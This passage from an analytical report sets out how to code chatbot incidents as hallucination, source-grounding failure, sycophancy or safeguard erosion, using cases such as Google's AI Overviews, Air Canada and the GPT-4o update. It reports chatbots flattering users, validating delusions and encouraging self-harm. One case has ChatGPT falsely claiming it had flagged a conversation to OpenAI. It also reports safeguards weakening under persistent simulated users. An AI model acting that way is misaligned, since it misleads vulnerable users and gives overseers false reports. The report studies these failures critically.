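If the search found nothing relevant, the code is hallucination because the figure came from no source. Coders can record the missing rules as a contributing factor. If a relevant source was in the context window but the answer didn't use it, the incident is harder to code because the wrong figure didn't come from a document either. Source-grounding failure is still the better code because the model already had the right answer in its context, so adding documents would not have helped.

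### Comparing the answer with its source

The coder compares the answer with the source it cites, using the version from the date of the incident, because a company may correct a page soon after a journalist asks about it. An archived copy or a screenshot in a court file will do. If the answer and source agree, the coder has to check whether the source was right. If they conflict, the system probably misread or ignored the source. If the source doesn't address the claim, the citation doesn't support it. If no such source exists, the system probably invented it, and the code is hallucination.

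The page an answer links to may not be the one the model used. Only a log of the retrieved passages can show which page the model used, and normally only the operator has that log.

If the coder can't obtain the source, the mechanism should be "unknown", with hallucination and source-grounding failure listed as candidates. The note should give the link's address, the date the coder tried it and any details about the page from the news report. If a journalist saw the page and described the mismatch, the coder can use "source-grounding failure (potential)". The system may have searched even if its answer has no links, since a product can search without showing what it found.

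### Jokes and satire in Google's answers

In May 2024, Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are machine-written summaries above its search results. Within days, users were sharing absurd examples. Fortune (2024) reported that one overview advised stirring an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day. The AI Incident Database records these errors together as *Incident 693*.

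The answers about glue and rocks are easy to code because people found their sources. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers*, the glue answer apparently came from an 11-year-old Reddit comment and the rocks answer from The Onion, a satirical publication. The Reddit comment recommends the same amount of glue, an eighth of a cup, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Both answers are source-grounding failures in which the system found a bad source.

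Google's own account, *AI Overviews*, gives much the same explanation. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages deal with the question. But a maker of geological software had republished the satire on its website, and the overview linked to that page. Google also blamed joke forum posts for the glue answer. It claimed that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" because it had built them to show only information backed by top search results.

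This explanation benefits Google by shifting some of the blame to the web, but outsiders could check it for these two answers. Other parts of Google's account are harder to check. Google reported that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature, but gave no rate for either. It also found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers, so it isn't an error rate.

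Another error in the same record occurred when Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had. The overview named Barack Obama and cited a chapter in an academic book, *Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?* The Independent's *Cats on the moon?* reported that the chapter mentioned the false theory without endorsing it, so the system had misread a good source. The database describes the answer as "reflecting fringe conspiracy theories", which could lead a coder to look for a bad website as the source.

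One incident number therefore covers two points of failure. Google's main fixes were limiting satire and user-written posts and detecting nonsensical questions, none of which would have stopped the system from misreading a historian's work.

Coders also have to check that an overview was real. Google complained of many faked screenshots, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

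### The link in Air Canada's chatbot

Incident 639 looks like a clear source-grounding failure. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

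The answer clearly contradicts the linked page, but the chatbot may not have contained a language model that could misread it. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, a spokesperson said the airline had developed it "before generative AI capabilities … became available". The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which fits that account. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, an analysis by a Canadian law firm, also suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to prewritten answers. If so, an employee probably wrote the wrong sentence or forgot to update it, and the link was part of the script.

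Many descriptions of the case are more certain than the evidence allows. Yao's headline, *Air Canada Held Responsible for Chatbot's Hallucinations*, attributes the error to hallucination, which nobody had established. Yao also writes that the chatbot went into operation "last summer", apparently the summer of 2023, after Moffatt used it. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) refers to "the AI system's malfunction". Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, blames the lack of any component that checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policies. This may be correct even if the answers were scripted, but a missing check doesn't explain where the false sentence came from.

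The AI Incident Database's record on Air Canada, *Incident 639*, has the same machine-assigned MIT codes as its record on AI Overviews: "False or misleading information", caused by AI, unintentional. The codes don't show that AI Overviews copied satire, while Air Canada's system may have given a scripted answer. The best mechanism entry for Air Canada is "unknown", with an error in a scripted answer as the leading candidate. Counts of language-model failures should exclude the incident unless better evidence appears.

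### False quotations from real decisions

For Incident 1572, the product is known but the step that failed isn't. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US appeal court, dealt with two briefs by Steven Howe, a court-appointed defence lawyer. The main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", after the AI platform of the legal research service Westlaw. Howe said that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours.

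The judges looked up the quotations, as a coder should. Three of them, one attributed to the commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and two to earlier decisions of the same court, did not appear in the cited sources. The judges also searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a mix-up of citations was unlikely. The brief also misrepresented both decisions. It cited *Washington* as a case in which the court had reversed a sentencing enhancement for the defendant's role, but the court had upheld it. It cited *Anthony* for a lack of evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although that defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

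Because the authorities were real, the Sixth Circuit distinguished these errors from "hallucinations" that feature fictitious cases. That distinction doesn't identify the failure mechanism. If CoCounsel had the text of *Washington* in its context window, it misread or ignored a source, which is a source-grounding failure. If it had only the name and the citation, it invented a quotation from a real case, which is hallucination. The court didn't say which precedents CoCounsel retrieved, so either mechanism is possible.

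Improper use, by contrast, is well supported as a second code. Howe admitted that he had not adequately checked the draft, and the court denied him payment, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026) records the false quotations and these consequences but has no taxonomy codes.

Even a citation to a nonexistent case doesn't prove hallucination if the tool searches the web. According to Incident 1682 in the AI Incident Database, a lawyer used a Google generative AI search tool and filed four citations to cases that don't exist. The tool may have made up the citations or found them in someone else's faulty brief.

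### Two studies of systems that search

The Sixth Circuit cites the 2025 Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in its warning about tools from trusted providers. In 2024 the researchers put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They judged by hand whether each answer was correct and the cited sources supported it. By their definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers and the Westlaw product in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, since Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025, after the tests.

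Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it claimed the support of a source that didn't provide it. The 17% to 33% therefore includes misread decisions and unsupported citations, so it is not a rate of invention. The causes they identified included poor retrieval, authorities that didn't apply, faulty reasoning and agreement with a mistaken premise in the question.

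*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, evaluated sourcing and accuracy separately. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

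If these percentages refer to the same set of answers, at least 11% had a serious sourcing problem but no major accuracy problem. A scheme that codes only false statements would miss those answers. But the graders in both studies saw the answers and links but not the retrieved passages, so neither study can show how often a model ignored a good source rather than misreading it.

### Whether the category should stay separate

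The best reason to keep source-grounding failure separate from hallucination is that they need different repairs. Removing satire from search results would not have stopped ChatGPT from inventing *Varghese*, because it wasn't searching. In MIT Technology Review's article, Suzan Verberne of Leiden University suggests telling the model to assess a retrieved document carefully before it answers, which can help only if the model has retrieved one. Bajaj assigns failures to the teams that would repair them, so an outdated document index counts as an integration failure and invented legal citations come under safety and compliance.

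Merging the two can also distort a study's conclusions. Le Jeune and colleagues included all false content in their largest category and concluded that "hallucination remains the primary challenge". But the incidents they reviewed included AI Overviews, whose most famous errors were jokes it had copied fairly accurately.

However, outsiders often can't see which step failed. The mechanism is still unclear in *Farris*, an unusually well-documented case with an admission from the lawyer and a search by three judges. If coders have to guess, the counts will partly reflect their guesses. The distinction also matters little to the user, who gets a wrong answer either way. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held the airline responsible without finding out how the chatbot worked, and wrote that "it makes no difference" whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot. A company can also use the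 distinction to make its product sound more reliable, as Google arguably did when it played down hallucination.

These objections are good reasons not to make coders choose, but they aren't reasons to drop the category. Li and colleagues' broad hallucination mode, which covers any false claim presented as fact, can serve as a parent code. A coder who can't obtain the source would enter the parent code and mark the narrower mechanism "unknown". A coder who has compared the answer with the source could add source-grounding failure, and a company with logs could also record where the failure occurred. Anyone who publishes counts should separately list the records that have only the parent code, since adding them to the narrow hallucinations would treat untraced errors as fabrications.

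## Coding sycophancy in chatbot incidents

A false claim in a chatbot's answer sometimes comes from the user. For example, a user writes that he has discovered a new branch of mathematics, and the chatbot congratulates him. Such agreement or flattery counts as sycophancy if it makes the answer less accurate or works against the user's own interest. Most published schemes have no category for sycophancy, so coders usually have to add one and define it themselves.

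Earlier studies mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader concept, social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts what the user wrote but validates the user. A coder who looked only for agreement with false statements would miss this exchange.

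Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. This is hard to code because a coder can read what a chatbot wrote but can't see what its training rewarded. A definition for incident records should therefore refer only to the chatbot's answer and what the user wrote before it.

### How training on approval can produce it

Fine-tuning makes a chatbot more likely to produce answers that score well, regardless of why they do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals behind ChatGPT's scores, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. If people give better ratings to answers that agree with them, the training will make agreement more common, even if nobody intended that.

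The balance between the signals therefore matters a great deal. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem, and two signals score two possible answers:

| Answer | Accuracy score | Approval score | Total if accuracy counts for 80% | Total if accuracy counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Warm praise | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

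Neither answer has changed between the last two columns, but the training now favours praise.

There is good evidence that people prefer agreement. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality than answers that disapproved of their conduct, and said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic model. But approval ratings may not be the only source of sycophancy. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model could also learn the habit from ordinary human writing. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher consider both explanations possible in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

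### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn model "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, was much more specific. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together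 had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the model anyway because of the users' response. Its release tests included no evaluation for sycophancy, and its safety tests concentrated on malicious users. The user trial was also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to please people would do well on these measures.

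Developers rarely describe the mechanism behind an incident in this much detail. Willison (2025), who had criticised the first post as thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. OpenAI's account is more credible than Microsoft's explanation of Tay or Google's of AI Overviews, because OpenAI blamed its own training and decision to release the model. A coder can enter sycophancy as the known mechanism for the update, but should code the contribution of each training change as "potential", because OpenAI presented that part as an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part".

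The posts are much weaker evidence about any single conversation. They can support a sycophancy code for a late April chat with the withdrawn version, but not for a chat in March. They also do not show that the restored version was free of sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update.

### Incidents involving delusions

The most serious allegations of sycophancy concern people who lost touch with reality while using a chatbot. *Incident 1106* in the AI Incident Database covers several of these cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, reportedly followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine and isolate himself. Police reportedly killed Alexander Taylor after he asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity. Other reports describe several involuntary psychiatric commitments and chatbots telling users to stop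 taking their medication.

The record is based on four press articles, three from Futurism and one from The New York Times. Its machine-assigned code, "Overreliance and unsafe use", describes how people used the chatbots, not why the chatbots answered as they did. A single mechanism code would probably be wrong for at least some of these people, because the record combines different users and products, including Microsoft's Copilot and unnamed therapy chatbots. Even for Torres, a coder would need to know whether he or ChatGPT first mentioned ketamine. Sycophancy is a good explanation if he raised it and ChatGPT approved, but agreement alone can't explain where the advice came from if ChatGPT suggested it.

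One reported exchange gives better evidence. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes a New York accountant, apparently Torres, who asked ChatGPT whether he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed it "with every ounce of my soul". ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall. The dangerous idea was already in his question, as a coder would expect with sycophancy. But this was one exchange from weeks of conversation, and ChatGPT might have been the first to suggest that beliefs could change reality. The same summary reports that ChatGPT "persuaded" a Toronto software developer, Anthony Tan, that he was living in a simulation. If the idea came from ChatGPT, sycophancy could explain its later agreement but not how the delusion began.

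The main evidence in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569* is a lawsuit. Michael Lines allegedly spent weeks in March 2025 discussing religious delusions with GPT-4o, after telling it about his bipolar disorder and medication. His complaint alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that he was Jesus. He later attempted suicide. These conversations took place before the April update, so a coder can't cite OpenAI's posts as proof of what went wrong in them.

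The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *ChatGPT-4o Allegedly Exacerbates Bipolar Disorder, Leading to Self-Harm* (2026) overstates this evidence when it treats the lawsuit and the reported facts as confirming the harm and calls the AI system's role "pivotal". A complaint can't confirm that role, because it sets out what one side intends to prove. It may quote real messages, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose them, and they could pick a few alarming replies from a conversation in which the chatbot also urged the user to see a doctor.

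The wording of a complaint can also leave unclear which codes apply. Engadget reports on a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whom Stein-Erik Soelberg killed. The estate claims that ChatGPT "validated and magnified" his paranoid beliefs. Validating a belief fits sycophancy, but magnifying it could mean that the chatbot invented additional threats, which might also need a hallucination code.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes another suit. A woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and that he used it to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. Encouraging the delusions would be sycophancy, but writing the reports on request may be unguarded misuse.

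Full transcripts can reveal failures that a summary leaves out. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) summarises the case of Allan Brooks, who spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT about a supposed mathematical breakthrough, which it repeatedly affirmed. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the conversation and noticed that after Brooks realised what was happening, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI and had submitted "multiple critical flags". ChatGPT may have been telling Brooks what he wanted to hear, but it also invented facts about its own actions, so the record should have a hallucination code as well.

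The OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. Chatbots often reinforced delusional thinking, encouraged or facilitated self-harm, and responded in kind when users expressed romantic feelings. These messages are much better evidence of what chatbots write than a complaint is. But transcripts from 19 people can't show how common such conversations are, or whether someone would have become ill without the chatbot.

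### What experiments have measured

Experiments can isolate the effect of a user's belief or of a chatbot's agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether training a model to sound warm makes it less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes their instructions to write replies like those of a "closest and most supportive friend".

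The team fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions included a false belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Others mentioned the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or the importance of the answer.

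Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points on the plain questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. Among the emotions, sadness had the largest effect.

The study is often reported less precisely. In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", but the paper reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. These measures are different, since a model that drops from 80% correct to 50% has lost 30 points but is 37.5% less accurate. The average of 7.43 points is also below that range, so the headline figure doesn't describe the typical result. The other well-known figure, that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs, does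 appear in the paper.

In the analysis of false beliefs, warm models still made 6.8 points more errors than the originals when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion. More than half of the 11-point gap therefore remained when there was no belief to agree with, so a friendly chatbot's mistake isn't necessarily sycophancy. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which is a good reason not to code sycophancy as a failure of safety guardrails. As a check, the team trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general probably didn't cause the extra errors. Commercial developers may use training that balances warmth and accuracy better.

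The Stanford-led experiments by Cheng and colleagues dealt with advice instead of facts. The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51% of cases on average. Across all the tests, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Most of these models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current products.

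They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. Compared with those who talked to the disapproving model, those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. However, the study had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing.

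Another experiment also varied the tone, which had no significant effect on how participants judged the conflict. A machine-like answer that approved of someone's conduct was about as influential as a friendly one. A coder should therefore look for unjustified agreement and give little weight to compliments or a chatty tone.

These results make it plausible that a chatbot's agreement influences users in real incidents. But a one-point shift after a short chat is very different from a psychotic episode, and the experiments can't establish what caused any particular episode.

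### Whether a study is an incident

The OECD's monitor has filed the Oxford experiment as an incident. Its entry, *Study Finds Warmer AI Chatbots Make More Mistakes and Spread Misinformation*, includes a machine-written explanation that the findings "demonstrate realized harm". They show no realized harm, because the researchers put test questions to models they had trained for the experiment, and no patient received the wrong medical answers. "Hazard" would be easier to defend under the OECD's definitions, since similar training in a real product could plausibly lead to harm.

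Other entries are even harder to use as records of events. The OECD's *AI Sycophancy and Rising Vulnerabilities Lead to Social and Cybersecurity Harms* combines a Stanford study of sycophancy with a security company's report of a 34.6% rise in AI-related vulnerabilities. Its *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* also covers Stanford research on sycophancy, along with work from MIT. If both entries refer to the same Stanford paper, a count of incidents would include that paper twice.

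A reasonable argument for recording some findings is that a study may be the only evidence of harm spread thinly over many people. The AI Incident Database also has such an entry, *Incident 1253*, on OpenAI's internal estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. Unlike the Oxford test questions, the estimate concerns real users, but it doesn't show how many were worse off because of ChatGPT.

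A research finding is better treated as evidence about incidents than as an incident. When a study identifies people who suffered harm, as the analysis of 19 users' messages did, each person's case could have its own record if enough detail is public. If a study only measures how models behave in tests, editors can link it to the relevant records as background. The OECD's monitor already has a suitable label, "Complementary Information", which it gives to some articles in its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*, including an unrelated guide to ChatGPT's app integrations. Studies without identifiable victims could have the same label, and incident counts should exclude them.

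### Testing for the effect of the user's belief

When coding sycophancy, it helps to ask whether the model would have said the same thing to a user who had not already expressed the belief. If not, and the agreement was unjustified, sycophancy is the likely mechanism. An answer the model would have given anyway probably has another cause, such as hallucination.

A single transcript seldom shows whether a chatbot was flattering the user or judged the claim badly, because it contains only the conversation in which the user stated the belief. According to the AI Incident Database, Jacob Irwin asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel, and it reportedly validated the theory. The transcript would look the same whether ChatGPT was flattering him or was bad at judging physics and would have approved the theory whoever proposed it.

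An investigator can separate these explanations by rerunning the conversation with one thing changed. In an invented case, a woman pastes three ordinary emails from her landlord into a chatbot and writes that they contain coded threats. The chatbot agrees, and she moves out. The investigator runs each version 20 times because a chatbot's answers vary between runs.

| Version of the conversation | Runs in which the chatbot finds threats |
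|---|---|
| The woman's original messages | 16 of 20 |
| The same emails with a neutral request to explain them | 2 of 20 |
| The same emails from a user who considers them harmless | 0 of 20 |

This result would be strong evidence of sycophancy. If the neutral version had produced threats in 15 runs, the better explanation would be that the model misread the emails.

Social sycophancy needs a different comparison, because approval of someone's conduct may not involve any factual belief that the investigator can remove. For a quarrel between two sisters, the investigator could describe the same events to the chatbot from each sister's side. A chatbot that always supports whichever sister is writing is probably being sycophantic.

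Long conversations are much harder to test. If a conversation has covered a delusion for weeks, deleting the user's latest statement of it changes very little, because earlier messages still contain it. The investigator would have to find out whether the user or the chatbot mentioned it first. The rerun also needs the original model version, the system instructions and any stored notes about the user. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, so a test without those notes could miss the problem. Outsiders usually can't restore all this, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the GPT-4o version it withdrew in April 2025.

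Most records will therefore justify only "sycophancy (potential)". A coder can enter this code if the evidence shows that the user expressed a belief or wanted approval, the chatbot then agreed, and the agreement was false or harmful. A complaint is enough for a potential code if the coder names it as the basis, so *Incident 1569* qualifies. The code should become "known" only after a convincing rerun, or after the developer confirms sycophancy in the version that the person used. If a report claims that a chatbot "reinforced delusions" but does not describe what either side wrote, the coder enters "unknown" and lists sycophancy as a candidate in the note.

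## Safeguards that weaken over long conversations

Some of the people in the delusion cases talked to a chatbot for weeks. Besides unjustified agreement, conversations that long can involve safeguard erosion, in which the chatbot's safeguards work at first but weaken as the conversation grows longer. In an invented case, a student writes that she can't go on, and the chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line. Three weeks and 900 messages later, she writes almost the same words, and the chatbot offers only sympathy.

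A jailbreak can produce a similar answer, but the user chooses wording to get past a safeguard, and a coder can often identify the message that did it. Erosion doesn't require that intent, and the student may even have hoped to get the number again. No single message causes erosion, so deleting any one of the 900 would probably make little difference. A coder can't establish erosion from a screenshot of one bad answer, because the record must also include an earlier message of the same kind that the chatbot handled properly.

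### What OpenAI has acknowledged

The best evidence that safeguards weaken in a commercial product comes from its maker. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, states that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly recommends a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the exchange it may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

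OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations is credible because it was against the company's interest, but it gives neither a failure rate nor the conversation length at which the safeguards weaken. OpenAI also lists a separate problem, in which filters let harmful content through, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. This is a failure of safety guardrails, and it can happen as easily at the start of a conversation as late in one.

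### The Raine and Carrier cases

On the day OpenAI published this statement, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide in California in April 2025. The statement mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" but names nobody, so a coder can't cite it as an admission about Adam's conversations.

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that his parents allege GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent on it and encouraged his suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

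The rising number of flags is weak evidence of erosion. A weekly count depends on how much someone writes, and the complaint alleges that by March Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. If the allegation about the flags is true, detection, which is part of the safeguards, was still working in April, and the clearest failure is that the flags did not lead to effective action. To show erosion, a coder would need evidence that ChatGPT's replies to similar messages became less safe over those months.

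OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company partly blames Adam's "misuse" and argues that he broke terms of service that forbid asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also claims that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, but outsiders can't check this because the logs it submitted are sealed. A breach of the terms of service doesn't make the incident a jailbreak.

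The AI Incident Database records the death of Alice Carrier, who died by suicide in Montreal on 2 July 2025, aged 24, as Incident 1535. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 11 June 2026. She alleges that GPT-4o validated her daughter's suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from seeking human help in the hours before her death (insauga, *Canadian woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter's death*, 2026). The suit also alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about these thoughts more than a dozen times between March 2024 and July 2025 (Hutchings, *Canadian mother sues ChatGPT's owner, alleging AI chatbot encouraged her daughter’s suicide*, 2026). OpenAI's safety systems allegedly never flagged the conversations for human review or ended them (CP24, *Canadian mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*, 2026).

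A safeguard can erode only if it once worked. The lack of human review may not have been a malfunction, because OpenAI's August 2025 statement describes such review only for users who plan to harm others. Given these allegations, a guardrail failure or a missing safeguard is at least as likely as erosion. Even if ChatGPT's own replies turn out to have been safer in early 2024, the coder would have to consider whether a change of model explains the difference, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May of that year.

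No code for either case should treat the chatbot's role as established. On 3 February 2026, a judge combined the Raine suit with 11 others, including those of Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported this step and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which does not rule on what ChatGPT did. The combined proceeding was still open in late October, when another family's suit joined it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI earlier that month, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). No court had tested Kristie Carrier's allegations when she filed her suit in June.

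### Two experiments with simulated users

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested under controlled conditions whether safeguards weaken in three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The experiment used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate safety classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

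For short conversations, the researchers had both sides produce two alternative messages at every turn and followed every branch up to the sixth reply. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. For long conversations, they ran 2,500 per model and request without branching, up to the 51st reply.

| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
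| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS lost 44 percentage points by the sixth reply and another 18 over the next 45. This is quite different from a safeguard holding for weeks and then failing.

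The classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe later in the conversation, but the model's replies kept getting worse. The replies therefore probably depended on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, although the classifier may have missed harmful requests that were worded indirectly.

These results are hard to apply to the lawsuits, mainly because the simulated user was trying to get a harmful answer. A coder would call a similar real conversation a jailbreak if the user deliberately wore the safeguard down, but someone in distress may have no such aim. The models were also fairly small, and the researchers did not check the classifier's labels against human judgement. Salmani and Lewis offer a possible mechanism and do not claim that documented incidents demonstrate it. They also do not claim that length alone caused the decline, because the number of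 turns, the user's repeated requests and the model's earlier replies all increased together.

The other study, *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of rising emotion. It used simulated users based on 298 scenarios, many of them about people making excuses for bad conduct. Five models talked to each user twice, once with the user's emotions escalating in planned stages and once without, for a total of 2,980 conversations of about six turns each. Escalation raised the share of conversations with at least one breakdown from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 91% for Llama-3-8B. The other three models had breakdowns in more than 90% of conversations even without escalation.

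These percentages are not rates of safeguard erosion, because Deng and colleagues counted shallow sympathy and refusals repeated word for word as breakdowns, even though a repeated refusal means the safeguard held. The breakdown rate was 84% even in the benign scenarios without escalation. The category closest to erosion is inconsistent guidance, in which the model changes its moral advice between turns without a reason.

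A language model assigned the breakdown labels. Three people reviewed 100 of them and accepted 92 by majority vote, though their agreement with one another was low after correcting for chance. The conversations with and without escalation were equally long, so the comparison measures the effect of emotion, not length. A real conversation may become longer and more emotional at the same time, and a coder who has only the transcript can't easily separate their effects.

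### More turns give more chances to fail

A long conversation can produce an unsafe reply even if the safeguards never weaken. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving an unsafe reply at every turn, regardless of what came before. The chance that its first 100 replies are all safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 63%, compared with about 10% over ten turns.

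A second hypothetical chatbot never fails in its first 50 replies but has a 2% chance of failing at each of the next 50. Its safeguards weaken over the conversation, but its total risk of failing is almost the same as the first's.

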